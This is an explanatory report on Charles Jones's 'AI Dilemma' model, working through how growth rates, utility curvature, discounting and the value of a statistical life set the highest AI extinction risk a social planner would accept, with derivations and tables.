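# How the assumed growth rate changes the highest AI extinction risk a planner would accept

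## What is a maximum acceptable extinction risk, and how is it calculated?

The maximum acceptable extinction risk is the highest probability of human extinction that a decision-maker would accept in return for some benefit. Economists have begun to calculate it for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because many leading figures in the field expect the technology to raise living standards greatly but also see some chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Anyone deciding whether to build or stop such a system has to weigh that benefit against that risk.

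The best-known version of the calculation comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones. He supposes that AI either raises growth to 10% a year or, with some one-time probability, kills everyone. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for the past 150 years. Over 40 years, income slightly more than doubles at 2% growth and rises about 55-fold at 10%. In a set of lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones asks the audience what risk they would take, giving 1% and 10% as examples. He calls this the Oppenheimer question, after the physicists who worked out, before the first atomic test, the odds that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They found that the chance was very small, and Jones asks how small it would need to be to be acceptable.

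### The break-even rule

Suppose a planner has to choose for everybody. If the planner forgoes the AI, people get an ordinary future, whose total value is U(no AI). If the planner uses it, there is a probability δ (delta) that everyone dies at once, and a probability 1 − δ that humanity survives and enjoys a richer future worth U(AI). Extinction counts as zero. So the planner accepts the AI as long as the value of the good outcome, marked down for the chance of never reaching it, is at least the value of going without:

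(1 − δ) × U(AI) ≥ U(no AI)

Raise δ until the two sides are equal and you have the risk threshold, written δ*:

δ* = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI)

If survival with AI is worth 25% more than the ordinary future, the maximum acceptable extinction risk is 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%. If it is worth twice as much, the maximum is 50%. If AI adds nothing, the maximum is zero.

δ* depends only on the ratio of the two values. Multiplying both by the same number leaves δ* unchanged, which is why it doesn't depend on the size of the population. Adding the same positive number to both moves the ratio towards one and lowers δ*. Much of the difficulty in this subject is deciding what number to add.

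The threshold is calculated from what people stand to gain and lose, not from how dangerous AI is, so a threshold of 20% would not mean that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Estimates of the actual risk come from other sources, such as a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers cited by Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* The median estimate in that survey was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Two people who agree on the threshold can still disagree about what to do if one believes the risk is 5% and the other believes it is 10%.

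The threshold is not a recommendation either. Jones writes that he does not aim for an exact answer, since it depends on quantities that nobody can determine precisely. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports his caution that none of the results are predictive or prescriptive. In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones called the exercise a toy model and said there was no way he would take the one-in-three gamble on extinction that one version of it favours.

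### The planner and the discount rate

Economists use an imagined planner to add up the interests of many people. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study the same question using what they call a benevolent social planner. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity.) In both papers, the planner maximizes expected total human wellbeing, where "expected" means weighted by probability.

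For this planner, a 10% chance that everybody dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones points out that many people feel the two should not be equal, and that giving extra weight to extinction would lower the maximum acceptable risk.

Wellbeing also has to be added up over time, and here the planner discounts: a year of wellbeing in the far future counts for less than a year of wellbeing now. In symbols, with c(t) for consumption per person in year t and u for the wellbeing that it brings,

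U = ∫ e^(−rt) u(c(t)) dt, from now onwards without end.

The constant population factor cancels, so it does not appear. Jones calculates the effective discount rate, r, as pure time preference (the planner's impatience) minus the birth rate plus the ordinary death rate. Births lower r because they mean more people will be alive later to benefit, and deaths raise it because they mean fewer. In his baseline, pure time preference minus the birth rate is 1% a year and the death rate is another 1%, so r is 2%. The risk of extinction from AI enters separately, as δ.

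At a 2% discount rate, a year of wellbeing 35 years from now has about half the weight of the same year today, and an endless future has 50 times the weight of the present year in total. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024), a summary of Jones for non-economists, puts the rates the American and British governments use at roughly 2–4%. Government rates usually apply to money rather than wellbeing, so they are only loosely comparable. Growiec and Prettner test rates from 0.2% to 5%.

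### Utility, curvature and the value of being dead

How much better off does extra consumption make a person? Economists answer with a utility function, a formula that turns consumption into wellbeing. Jones uses this one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

When γ (gamma) equals 1, the fraction is undefined, so the natural logarithm replaces it and u(c) = ū + log c.

The curvature, γ, controls how fast an extra dollar loses its worth as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3. In his San Francisco talk, Jones explained the higher values of γ by saying that he didn't need a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone; he needed more days to enjoy the life he had.

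The same number, γ, also measures aversion to risk. Suppose a coin toss permanently doubles your consumption if it lands heads and cuts it if it lands tails. With log utility (γ = 1), you would accept a cut of up to half. With γ = 2 you would accept at most a third, and with γ = 3 about 24% (computed here). Jones uses values of 1, 2 and 3. Growiec and Prettner, who write θ for the same quantity, use values from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1 because most empirical estimates for individuals are in that range.

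Utility also includes a constant, ū, for every year of life. In most of economics, such a constant doesn't affect decisions. If you are choosing between saving and spending, for example, you will be alive either way, so both options include it. It matters here because one possible outcome is extinction.

Jones sets the utility of death at zero, which is an arbitrary choice of where the scale starts. A life worth living must then have positive utility, but for γ above 1 the fraction in the formula is always negative. With γ = 2, it equals −1 at today's consumption (taken as one unit) and −0.1 at ten times as much, and it approaches zero without reaching it as consumption grows. Without the constant ū, the planner would therefore prefer extinction to any level of consumption. Adding ū raises utility so that living is better than dying. It also sets an upper limit, because with γ above 1 no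 amount of consumption can raise the utility of a year of life above ū, whereas log utility rises without limit.

Growiec and Prettner keep the value of life above zero without a free constant. They measure consumption in multiples of a bare subsistence minimum and set utility to zero at that minimum. Life is then worth living for anyone above subsistence, but the formula itself determines how much it is worth, and this accounts for much of the gap between their results and Jones's.

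### What a year of life is worth

To choose ū, Jones needs evidence on how people weigh staying alive against consuming more. He uses the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how safe to make roads and how clean to make the air. It measures what people would pay to avoid small risks of death, not the worth of any particular person. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and that total is the value of a statistical life. According to Jones, American agencies use about $10 million or more. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, May 2026) still uses $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income per head.

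A typical 40-year-old American has perhaps 40 years left, so ten million dollars works out to $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, and $250,000 is 6.25 times that, which Jones rounds to 6. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption, a ratio he writes as v.

It may look odd that a year alive could be worth more than everything you consume in it. The reason is that the last dollar you spend is a poor guide to the first. Food and shelter are worth far more to you than they cost, and to lose the year is to lose those as well. The formal definition captures this:

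v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The numerator is the total wellbeing from a year of life, compared with being dead. The denominator is the year's consumption multiplied by u′, the wellbeing added by one more dollar of consumption, so every dollar is counted at the value of the last one. If every dollar added the same wellbeing and ū were zero, v would be exactly 1.

With today's consumption as one unit, u′ equals 1 whatever the curvature, so v equals today's utility, which must be 6. This determines ū. For log utility, log 1 is zero, so ū = 6. For γ = 2, ū − 1 = 6, so ū = 7. For γ = 3, ū − ½ = 6, so ū = 6.5. The three planners agree on what a year of life is worth today and differ only in how much better it could get.

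The figure of 6 is rough. In his paper on safety spending, Jones puts American consumption at about $56,000 per person in 2023, and dividing the same $250,000 by that gives about 4.5. The value of a statistical life is also estimated from how people deal with tiny risks, while the threshold applies it to risks a thousand times larger, which nobody has had the chance to accept or refuse in a market. This extrapolation depends on the assumed utility function. How far v can reasonably be disputed is covered in the comparison of the two published calibrations.

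### A worked example

In the simplest case, the AI either kills everyone or immediately and permanently doubles consumption, with no growth before or after. Every future year is then the same, so the discount rate multiplies both sides by 50 and cancels, leaving only the ratio of two yearly utilities.

For γ = 2, a year at today's consumption is worth 7 − 1 = 6, and a year at doubled consumption is worth 7 − ½ = 6.5. The highest extinction risk the planner would accept for the doubling is therefore 1 − 6/6.5, or 7.7%. At that risk, the planner has a 92.3% chance of 6.5, which has an expected value of 6, the same as today.

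The table shows this calculation for all three curvatures, and also for a tenfold rise. The figures are new calculations using Jones's utility function with v = 6; he does not publish this example.

| Curvature | Utility today | Utility if consumption doubles | Threshold | Utility if it rises tenfold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log) | 6 | 6.69 | 10.4% | 8.30 | 27.7% |
| γ = 2 | 6 | 6.50 | 7.7% | 6.90 | 13.0% |
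| γ = 3 | 6 | 6.375 | 5.9% | 6.495 | 7.6% |

A planner with log utility would accept at most about a 10% risk of extinction in exchange for permanently doubling everyone's income. The maximum is this low because doubling income adds only 0.69 to a life already worth v = 6. The maximum equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and v, or 0.69/6.69. If v were 4.5, it would rise to about 13%.

Raising consumption tenfold instead of doubling it more than triples the log planner's utility gain, from 0.69 to 2.30. The larger increase adds hardly any utility for the planner with γ = 3, because doubling consumption already brings utility to 6.375, close to its upper limit of 6.5.

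The acceptable risk also depends on how much people consume to begin with. Jones observes that the poor should be more willing than the rich to take such a gamble, and the same arithmetic supports this. Someone with γ = 2 who lives on half the average American consumption has a yearly utility of 7 − 2 = 5. Doubling their consumption raises it to 6, so their threshold is 16.7% (again computed here), compared with 7.7% for someone at the American average. Since most of the world is poorer than the United States, a planner for the whole world would get a different threshold from a planner for Americans alone.

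In Jones's question, consumption rises gradually rather than in a sudden jump. At 10% growth a year, it takes about seven years to double and 23 years to increase tenfold, and discounting gives less weight to gains the later they arrive. The alternative, ordinary growth of 2% a year, would make people nearly 60% richer over the same 23 years with no risk from the AI.

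## How far does the threshold move between modest and explosive growth?

To compare two futures that both grow, Jones has the planner decide once, at the start, whether to use the AI. If the planner forgoes it, consumption per person grows at a baseline rate, g0, forever. If the planner uses it, everyone dies at once with probability δ; otherwise consumption grows at a faster rate, g, forever. The planner can't switch the AI off later, but it poses no danger after the first moment. In the paper's simpler model, according to a Markus' Academy (2023) summary of a lecture by Jones, the planner instead chooses how intensively to use the AI, which amounts to choosing how many years to use it.

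Jones sets g0 at 2%, in line with past American growth. He notes in his slides that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet did not speed up that growth. For g he tries 10%, which he calls extraordinarily rapid, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In the kind of growth model he has in mind, where researchers produce new ideas, reaching 10% would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as before. The only other case he calculates is a singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. He leaves out modest gains of a percentage point or less, and the 20–30% annual growth that Growiec and Prettner think possible if output comes to grow as fast as computing power has.

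### Deriving the formula

Jones writes the threshold as a ratio of two long expressions. If AI doesn't affect ordinary mortality, the ratio simplifies to a short formula that holds for any growth rate.

Take today's consumption as one unit. After t years of growth at rate g, consumption is e^(gt), and for γ above 1 a year of life then brings utility of

ū − e^(−(γ−1)gt) / (γ−1)

The first term is the upper limit on utility. The second is how far below that limit people still are, and it shrinks at a rate of (γ−1)g a year as they get richer.

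The planner discounts both terms at rate r and adds them up over all future years. A constant ū adds up to ū/r. The shortfall shrinks and loses weight at the same time, so it declines at a combined rate of r + (γ−1)g, and its total is its starting size divided by that rate. The whole future is therefore worth

U(g) = ū/r − 1 / {(γ−1) × [r + (γ−1)g]}

Nobody observes ū, but there is evidence on v, the value of a year of life, and at today's consumption ū = v + 1/(γ−1). Substituting this and multiplying through by r gives something simpler:

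r × U(g) = v + g / [r + (γ−1)g]

The left-hand side is the steady utility, the constant yearly utility that the planner would value as highly as the whole growing future. On the right, v is the steady utility if consumption stayed at today's level, and the fraction is what growth adds.

The threshold is the gain from using the AI divided by the value of the future with it, or [U(g) − U(g0)] / U(g). In the gain, v cancels, leaving the difference between two fractions:

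g / [r + (γ−1)g] − g0 / [r + (γ−1)g0] = r(g − g0) / {[r + (γ−1)g] × [r + (γ−1)g0]}

Dividing this by v + g / [r + (γ−1)g] removes the bracket containing g, and the result is

δ* = r(g − g0) / {[r + (γ−1)g0] × [vr + g(1 + (γ−1)v)]}

With log utility, γ − 1 is zero and most of the formula disappears:

δ* = (g − g0) / (vr + g)

A higher v lowers the threshold because there is more to lose. A higher g0 lowers it because people would have become rich anyway. A higher γ also lowers it. Markus' Academy lists these three effects for the singularity, and under the formula, they hold for any growth rate above the baseline.

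The discount rate appears in both versions of the formula, although it did not matter when consumption doubled overnight. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Toby Ord shows that discounting cancels whenever the benefit multiplies wellbeing by the same factor in every year. A planner who can multiply all future wellbeing by k will accept a survival probability as low as 1/k, whatever the discount rate. Faster growth doesn't meet that condition because the two futures start at the same level of consumption and diverge gradually, so the planner has to decide how much the later years count.

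### The published thresholds

At 10% growth, Jones's planner accepts an extinction risk of at most 35.0% if γ is 1.01, 4.9% if γ is 2 and 1.9% if γ is 3. For an immediate singularity, the figures are 93.4%, 7.1% and 2.6%.

Jones keeps γ above 1 throughout this part of the paper, so 1.01 serves as an approximation to log utility (γ = 1). With exactly log utility, the threshold is slightly higher at 10% growth, 36.4%, and is 100% for a singularity. In that case the planner would accept any extinction risk short of certainty, a result Jones finds unappealing.

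These figures come from Jones's November 2023 working paper, and other accounts of his results differ a little. His July 2025 slides give 33% for log utility and "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. The 33% matches his simpler model, in which the risk accumulates for as long as the AI runs. The second figure fits the working paper's result for γ = 3 but is less than half its result for γ = 2. Houlden also describes a version of the model in which society can discount the future at a different rate from individuals, which also changes the thresholds. None of this affects the main pattern. Going from near-log utility to γ = 2 cuts the threshold to about a seventh at 10% growth and to about a thirteenth in the singularity case.

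### From an extra tenth of a point to 30% a year

The table applies the formula to growth rates that Jones does not report, using his baseline values of g0 = 2%, r = 2% and v = 6. All the figures were calculated for this report, and those for γ = 2 and γ = 3 match his at 10% growth and in the singularity.

| Growth with AI | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 0.71% | 0.19% | 0.08% |
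| 2.5% | 3.4% | 0.85% | 0.37% |
| 3% | 6.7% | 1.5% | 0.65% |
| 5% | 17.6% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 36.4% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 66.7% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Immediate singularity | 100% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

The smallest gains are plausible. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on Jones's latest paper, Conversable Economist reads him as expecting AI to add only modestly to total growth in the medium term. In Jones's account, large gains will not come until machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back.

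The threshold for 10% growth with γ = 2 comes from comparing the value of the future with AI to that of the ordinary future, which has 2% growth. The upper limit on utility, ū, is 7, and at a discount rate of 2% an endless stream of 7 a year is worth 7/0.02 = 350. The planner subtracts the discounted shortfall below this limit, which is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 at 2% growth and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.33 at 10% growth. The ordinary future is therefore worth 325 and the future with AI is worth 341.67, so the threshold is 1 − 325/341.67, or 4.9%.

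The short formula gives the same answer. The numerator is 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016. The first bracket in the denominator is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, and the second is 0.12 + 0.10 × 7 = 0.82. Their product is 0.0328, and 0.0016 / 0.0328 = 0.0488.

Ten per cent growth for ever improves on the ordinary future by only 5% in total utility. Dividing the two totals by 50 turns them into steady utilities of 6.5 and 6.83. With γ = 2, consuming c units gives a utility of 7 − 1/c, so the ordinary future is as good as doubling everyone's consumption today and keeping it there, while the future with AI is as good as multiplying it by six. On this utility function, having six times today's consumption is only slightly better than having twice as much.

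The same comparison gives quite different results under log utility. Growth now adds g/r to the steady utility v, and this term is 1 at 2% growth and 5 at 10%. With v = 6, the total is 7 for the ordinary future and 11 for the future with AI, so the threshold is 1 − 7/11, or 36.4%. At 30% growth, the total with AI rises to 21 and the threshold to 66.7%.

### Why the curve rises steeply and then flattens

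Near the baseline, the threshold rises almost in proportion to the extra growth. As growth increases from 2.1% to 2.5%, the AI's contribution rises fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, and all three thresholds rise by a factor of between four and five. In this range, each additional 0.1 points of growth raises the extinction risk a planner would accept by about 0.7 percentage points for the log planner, 0.17 for γ = 2 and 0.07 for γ = 3.

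The threshold responds much less to growth when growth is already high. Raising the growth rate from 10% to 30% multiplies the extra growth by three and a half, but the log planner's threshold less than doubles. The threshold rises by 1.4 percentage points with γ = 2 and by less than half a point with γ = 3.

The threshold flattens partly because it is the gain as a share of everything the planner stands to lose in the good future, and a bigger gain means there is more to lose. For the log planner, this is the only cause of the flattening. Each extra point of growth adds another 0.5 to the steady utility, however fast the economy is already growing, but the share can't exceed 100%. With γ above 1, the gain itself also levels off, because utility has an upper limit.

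How fast does growth have to be before most of the effect has been used up? Setting the threshold equal to half its singularity value and solving for g gives

g = 2g0 + vr / [1 + (γ−1)v]

A planner's threshold reaches half the highest level that any growth rate could justify when growth equals the sum of two parts. The first is twice the baseline growth rate, or 4%. The second is 0.12/7, or 1.7 percentage points, for γ = 2, and 0.12/13, or 0.9 points, for γ = 3. The halfway point is therefore growth of about 5.7% for γ = 2 and about 4.9% for γ = 3. For the log planner, whose highest possible threshold is 100%, the same formula gives a threshold of 50% at 16% growth. A log threshold of 90% would take growth of 128% a year, which multiplies consumption by about 3.6 every year because growth compounds continuously in this model.

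Jones told SIEPR that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". Harsimony's online commentary on the paper, *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), likewise finds that going from 10% to infinite growth barely changes the results. Both remarks are roughly right for γ of 2 or 3 but slightly overstated, because at 10% growth the threshold has reached 68% of its maximum with γ = 2 and 73% with γ = 3. They are wrong with log utility, where the threshold still rises from 36% to 100% as growth goes from 10% to infinity.

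When γ is 2 or more, the acceptable risk differs by only a few percentage points whether AI brings 10% growth, 30% growth or a singularity. Going from 2.1% to 5% growth makes a much larger proportional difference, multiplying the threshold by about 17 with γ = 2 and about 15 with γ = 3.

### How long the growth lasts

The model makes the strong assumption that fast growth never ends. After a century at 10%, consumption would be about 22,000 times today's level. If the thresholds depended on what happens after that, readers would have good reason to distrust them.

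With log utility, the threshold depends on how long fast growth lasts. About 41% of the log planner's gain from 10% growth comes from years more than a century away. If growth runs at 10% for 20 years and then returns to 2%, with people keeping the higher level of consumption they have reached, the threshold falls from 36.4% to 15.9%. If the fast period lasts 40 years, the threshold is 23.9% (all computed here).

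With γ = 2, less than 3% of the gain comes from beyond the first century. The threshold is 4.5% if fast growth lasts 20 years, 4.8% if it lasts 40 years, and 4.9% if it is permanent. With γ = 3, the threshold is 1.9% to one decimal place whether fast growth lasts 20 years or forever. Planners with these values of γ get most of the benefit from the first few doublings of income, so doubts about growth in the distant future affect their low thresholds much less than the high ones.

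### What would have happened without AI

The gain also depends on g0, the growth rate without AI, and the historical average may be a poor estimate of it. Jones raises what he calls a pessimistic possibility. AI may be only the latest in a line of great ideas that have kept growth at 2%, and growth would slow without it. Growth statistics would then show no acceleration. It would still be a mistake to set g0 equal to g, which would give a threshold of zero, because g should be compared with the slower growth that AI prevented.

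If growth would have dropped to 1% without AI and stays at 2% with it, the threshold is 7.1% for log utility, 2.6% for γ = 2 and 1.3% for γ = 3 (computed here). All three are higher than for an AI that raises growth from 2% to 3% (twice as high for γ = 3), because an extra percentage point of growth is worth more to people when growth would otherwise be lower.

Small disagreements about growth without AI matter most when the expected gain from AI is small. Growiec and Prettner put this baseline at 1.75% instead of 2%. Using their figure in Jones's model, with everything else unchanged, raises the γ = 2 threshold at 10% growth only from 4.9% to 5.4%. At 2.1% growth, the threshold rises from 0.19% to 0.70%, because AI's contribution to growth increases from 0.1 to 0.35 percentage points. A threshold for modest growth is therefore hard to state confidently, even for someone who is sure about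 γ and v.

### What faster growth can justify

The formula can also be solved for the growth rate that would make a given extinction risk acceptable. For a 1% risk, the log planner needs growth of about 2.1% a year, the planner with γ = 2 needs 2.6% and the planner with γ = 3 needs 3.9% (computed here).

The log planner would accept a 5% extinction risk, one of the two median estimates in the survey of AI researchers, for growth of only 2.7%. The planner with γ = 2 would need 10.7%, slightly more than Jones's fast-growth case. The planner with γ = 3 would refuse at any growth rate, because even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 2.6%. At a 10% risk, the survey's other median, the log planner would need 3.6% growth and the other two would refuse at any growth rate.

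Raising the assumed growth rate from 2.1% to 30% multiplies the threshold by about 27 if γ is 3, by 34 if γ is 2 and by 94 with log utility. That is enough to raise the acceptable risk from one or two in a thousand to several per cent with the same utility function.

Explosive growth can't produce thresholds in the tens of per cent unless curvature (γ) is low as well. For the planner to accept a 50% risk for 30% growth, γ has to be about 1.06 or less, and even for an immediate singularity it can't be above about 1.13. A γ below 2 can also rule out such gambles. At around 1.5, which is where harsimony puts people's measured γ, the threshold is 10.3% at 10% growth, 14.1% at 30% and 16.7% for a singularity (again computed here).

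Low curvature alone doesn't produce high thresholds either. A log planner offered an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would accept a risk of at most 0.71%, less than a planner with γ = 3 would accept for growth of 5%. The choice of utility function matters most when growth is fast. The log threshold is about 8 times the γ = 3 threshold at 2.1% growth, 19 times at 10%, and 29 times at 30%.

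## Why does utility curvature decide how much growth matters?

Faster growth makes consumption double sooner, but curvature (γ) determines how much each doubling is worth. With log utility (γ = 1), every doubling adds 0.69 to a year's utility. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before: 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. With γ = 3, each adds a quarter as much as the one before. Below γ = 1, each doubling adds more than the last, and at γ = 0.7 it adds 23% more.

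The value of endless doublings therefore depends on γ. It can be infinite, it can be finite but keep rising with the growth rate, or it can stay below a fixed limit however high the growth rate is.

### Curvature of 1 or less

If γ = 0.7 and growth is 10% a year, consumption doubles about every seven years, and each doubling adds 23% more utility than the last. Discounting at 2% a year takes only 13% off the value of anything that arrives seven years later. Each doubling is therefore worth more to the planner than the one before, even after discounting, and total discounted utility has no limit.

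Discounted welfare becomes infinite once (1−γ)g is at least r, or equivalently once growth is at least r/(1−γ). With γ = 0.7 and r = 2%, that happens at about 6.7% growth. Below that rate, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept rises from 15% at 3% growth to 54% at 5% and 79% at 6% (all computed here). At or above 6.7% growth, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction, because even a tiny chance of an infinite benefit has infinite expected value.

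Such a planner also has no reason to make the AI safer, because an AI with a 1% extinction risk and one with a 99% risk both have infinite expected value. The expected value is infinite only if the fast growth never ends. If growth runs at 10% for a century and then returns to 2%, the threshold is 73%, and if the 10% growth lasts only 40 years, the threshold is 43% (computed here).

With log utility, total utility stays finite at every finite growth rate. Even if consumption grew at 100% a year, a planner with Jones's baseline values would accept at most an 87.5% risk of extinction. This limit approaches 100% only as the growth rate approaches infinity.

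### The ceiling above γ = 1

For γ above 1, letting g go to infinity in the threshold formula gives the highest extinction risk that any growth rate can justify:

δ*max = r / {[r + (γ−1)g0] × [1 + (γ−1)v]}

It is easier to understand as a product:

δ*max = 1/[1 + (γ−1)v] × r/[r + (γ−1)g0]

The fraction 1/[1 + (γ−1)v] is the share of maximum utility that people don't yet have. With γ = 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so the fraction is one-seventh. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for a singularity would equal this fraction, because infinite consumption could add only the missing seventh.

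Ordinary growth would fill some of that room without any AI. After discounting, it would leave a fraction r/[r + (γ−1)g0] unfilled. With γ = 2 and 2% growth, the shortfall below maximum utility shrinks by 2% a year, which halves its discounted total. The AI can therefore add only half of one-seventh, or 7.1%.

| Curvature | Room for improvement today | Part left unfilled by ordinary growth | Highest threshold at any growth rate |
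|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.1 | 62.5% | 90.9% | 56.8% |
| γ = 1.5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| γ = 2 | 14.3% | 50.0% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 7.7% | 33.3% | 2.6% |
| γ = 5 | 4.0% | 20.0% | 0.8% |

The table uses Jones's baseline values, and its figures for γ = 2 and γ = 3 match his singularity results. Going from γ = 2 to γ = 3 cuts the room for improvement from one-seventh of maximum utility to one-thirteenth, because today's utility is 6 and the maximum is now 6.5. It also doubles the speed at which ordinary growth closes the gap, so the part left unfilled falls from a half to a third. The first change nearly halves the highest acceptable risk, and the second cuts what remains by a third.

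A planner with bounded utility may still accept a high risk of extinction. In the top row, where γ = 1.1, utility has an upper limit, as it does at γ = 3, yet the planner would accept a better-than-even chance of extinction for a singularity.

### What people's behaviour reveals about γ

Economists have estimated γ from how people save, work and take risks, and the estimates differ enough to change the result completely.

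Studies of saving measure the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is how strongly people respond to a higher interest rate by postponing consumption. If extra consumption quickly loses its value to someone, they will not give up much now to have more later, when they will be richer anyway. In the utility function Jones uses, the elasticity is exactly 1/γ. *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption* (Hall, 1988) compared the growth of American consumption with expected real interest rates over the twentieth century and found no strong evidence that the elasticity was above zero. An elasticity of 0.1 would put γ at 10.

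Guvenen's *Reconciling Conflicting Evidence on the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* explains why many macroeconomists could not believe a number that low. In standard models, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus γ times the growth rate of consumption. If γ were 10 and consumption grew at 2% a year, the interest rate would be at least 20%. At the same growth rate, a realistic interest rate of 3% requires γ to be no more than about 1.5.

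Guvenen attributes the disagreement to the two camps looking at different people. He built a model economy in which stockholders have an elasticity of about 1 and everyone else has one of about 0.1, values he took from earlier evidence. Stockholders own nearly all the wealth, so investment and output behave as if the elasticity were 1. Other households account for most of the consumption, and when Guvenen applied a method like Hall's to the model's aggregate consumption, he estimated an elasticity of about 0.25. In American data, the richest fifth of households held 83% of net worth but accounted for only about 30% of consumption.

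Havranek (2013), in *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, collected 2,735 estimates of the elasticity from 169 published studies. They averaged 0.5, and those in five leading journals averaged 0.9, close to the value of 1 that log utility implies. Havranek found that researchers seemed to leave up to three-quarters of their negative estimates unpublished, because a negative elasticity makes no theoretical sense, while keeping the implausibly large positive ones. After he corrected for this, the average fell to zero for studies of whole economies and to 0.3 to 0.4 for households that own assets. He regards the asset-holder range, which implies a γ of 2.5 to 3.3, as the best guide. Braun and Nakajima (2011), in *Making the Case for a Low Intertemporal Elasticity of Substitution*, defend a similar range of 0.35 to 0.5 with a model that can reconcile it with evidence of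 a large elasticity.

Evidence on how much people work suggests a low γ. A 1% rise in wages makes an hour of work pay 1% more, but it also makes people richer, which lowers the value of each dollar by γ per cent. If γ were well above 1, people would respond to higher wages by working much less. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, applied this reasoning to 33 sets of estimates of how hours, employment and earnings respond to wages and unearned income. The resulting values of γ averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.15 to 1.78. People may value consumption more when they work more, which would hide some of the curvature. Chetty used evidence on how far spending falls when people lose their jobs, become disabled or retire to put a limit on this effect, and at that limit the average rose to 0.97. He concluded that γ above 2 would require people to cut their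 hours more sharply after a wage rise than any of the studies had found.

At 10% growth, that adjustment from 0.71 to 0.97 lowers the threshold from 100% to 41% (computed here). At Chetty's upper bound of 2, the threshold is 4.9%.

Estimates from risk-taking vary most. In *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022) collected 1,021 such estimates from 92 studies that separated aversion to risk from willingness to shift consumption over time. Selective publication had inflated the average about sevenfold. The corrected average was 1 in economics journals and between 2 and 7 in finance journals, depending on the correction method. The journal version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), uses the same 1,021 estimates.

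| Evidence | Implied γ | Highest threshold at any growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Saving, elasticity of 0.1 (Hall) | 10 | 0.2% |
| Saving by asset holders (Havranek) | 2.5 to 3.3 | 4.0% to 2.0% |
| Saving (Braun and Nakajima) | 2 to 2.9 | 7.1% to 2.9% |
| Interest rate of 3% (Guvenen) | up to 1.5 | 16.7% or more |
| Work, average (Chetty) | 0.71 to 0.97 | 100% |
| Work, upper bound (Chetty) | 2 | 7.1% |
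| Risk, economics journals (Elminejad and colleagues) | 1 | 100% |
| Risk, finance journals (Elminejad and colleagues) | 2 to 7 | 7.1% to 0.4% |

The last column comes from the ceiling formula with Jones's baseline values. This calculation assumes that every estimate measures the γ the planner needs. Critics of the utility function dispute that assumption.

### One number doing three jobs

In the planner's calculation, γ measures risk aversion, willingness to shift consumption over time, and satiation, the speed at which extra consumption stops improving people's lives. These need not be the same. *Siblings, not triplets* (Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of more than 3,000 people, whose attitudes to risk, inequality between people living at the same time, and inequality over time were only weakly correlated. The survey was motivated by climate policy, where economists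 also use a single parameter for all three.

Meta-analyses also show that no single γ fits the estimates of both risk aversion and intertemporal elasticity. Elminejad and his colleagues find average risk aversion of 1 in economics, but they decline to recommend log utility because it also requires an intertemporal elasticity of 1, and the best estimate of that is around one-third.

Economists already have utility functions that separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. Guvenen uses one, known as Epstein–Zin preferences after the two economists who developed it. A simple version of the same idea shows how much the separation could matter here. Let the planner value each future exactly as before, but then raise that value to some power a before weighing it by its probability. Jones's planner has a = 1. A planner with a = ½ dislikes the gamble more than he does, and one with a = 2 minds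 it less. The threshold becomes

δ* = 1 − [U(no AI)/U(AI)]^a

At 10% growth, the log planner's threshold of 36% falls to 20% with a = ½ and rises to 60% with a = 2. For γ = 3, the threshold of 1.9% falls to 0.9% or rises to 3.7% with the same values of a (computed here). These values are only illustrations, but varying the attitude to risk across this range changes a small threshold by a factor of about four. Going from γ = 3 to log utility raises the threshold by a factor of 19, so most of γ's effect in this calculation comes from satiation.

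Evidence on work and saving deserves more weight than financial market prices because it is closer to the planner's question, which is how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Market prices may also reflect other reasons for avoiding risk. Chetty argues that they do, because people who tired of consumption as fast as some financial estimates imply would work far less when their wages rose. Estimates from work and saving differ, however, on whether γ is nearer to 1 or to 3.

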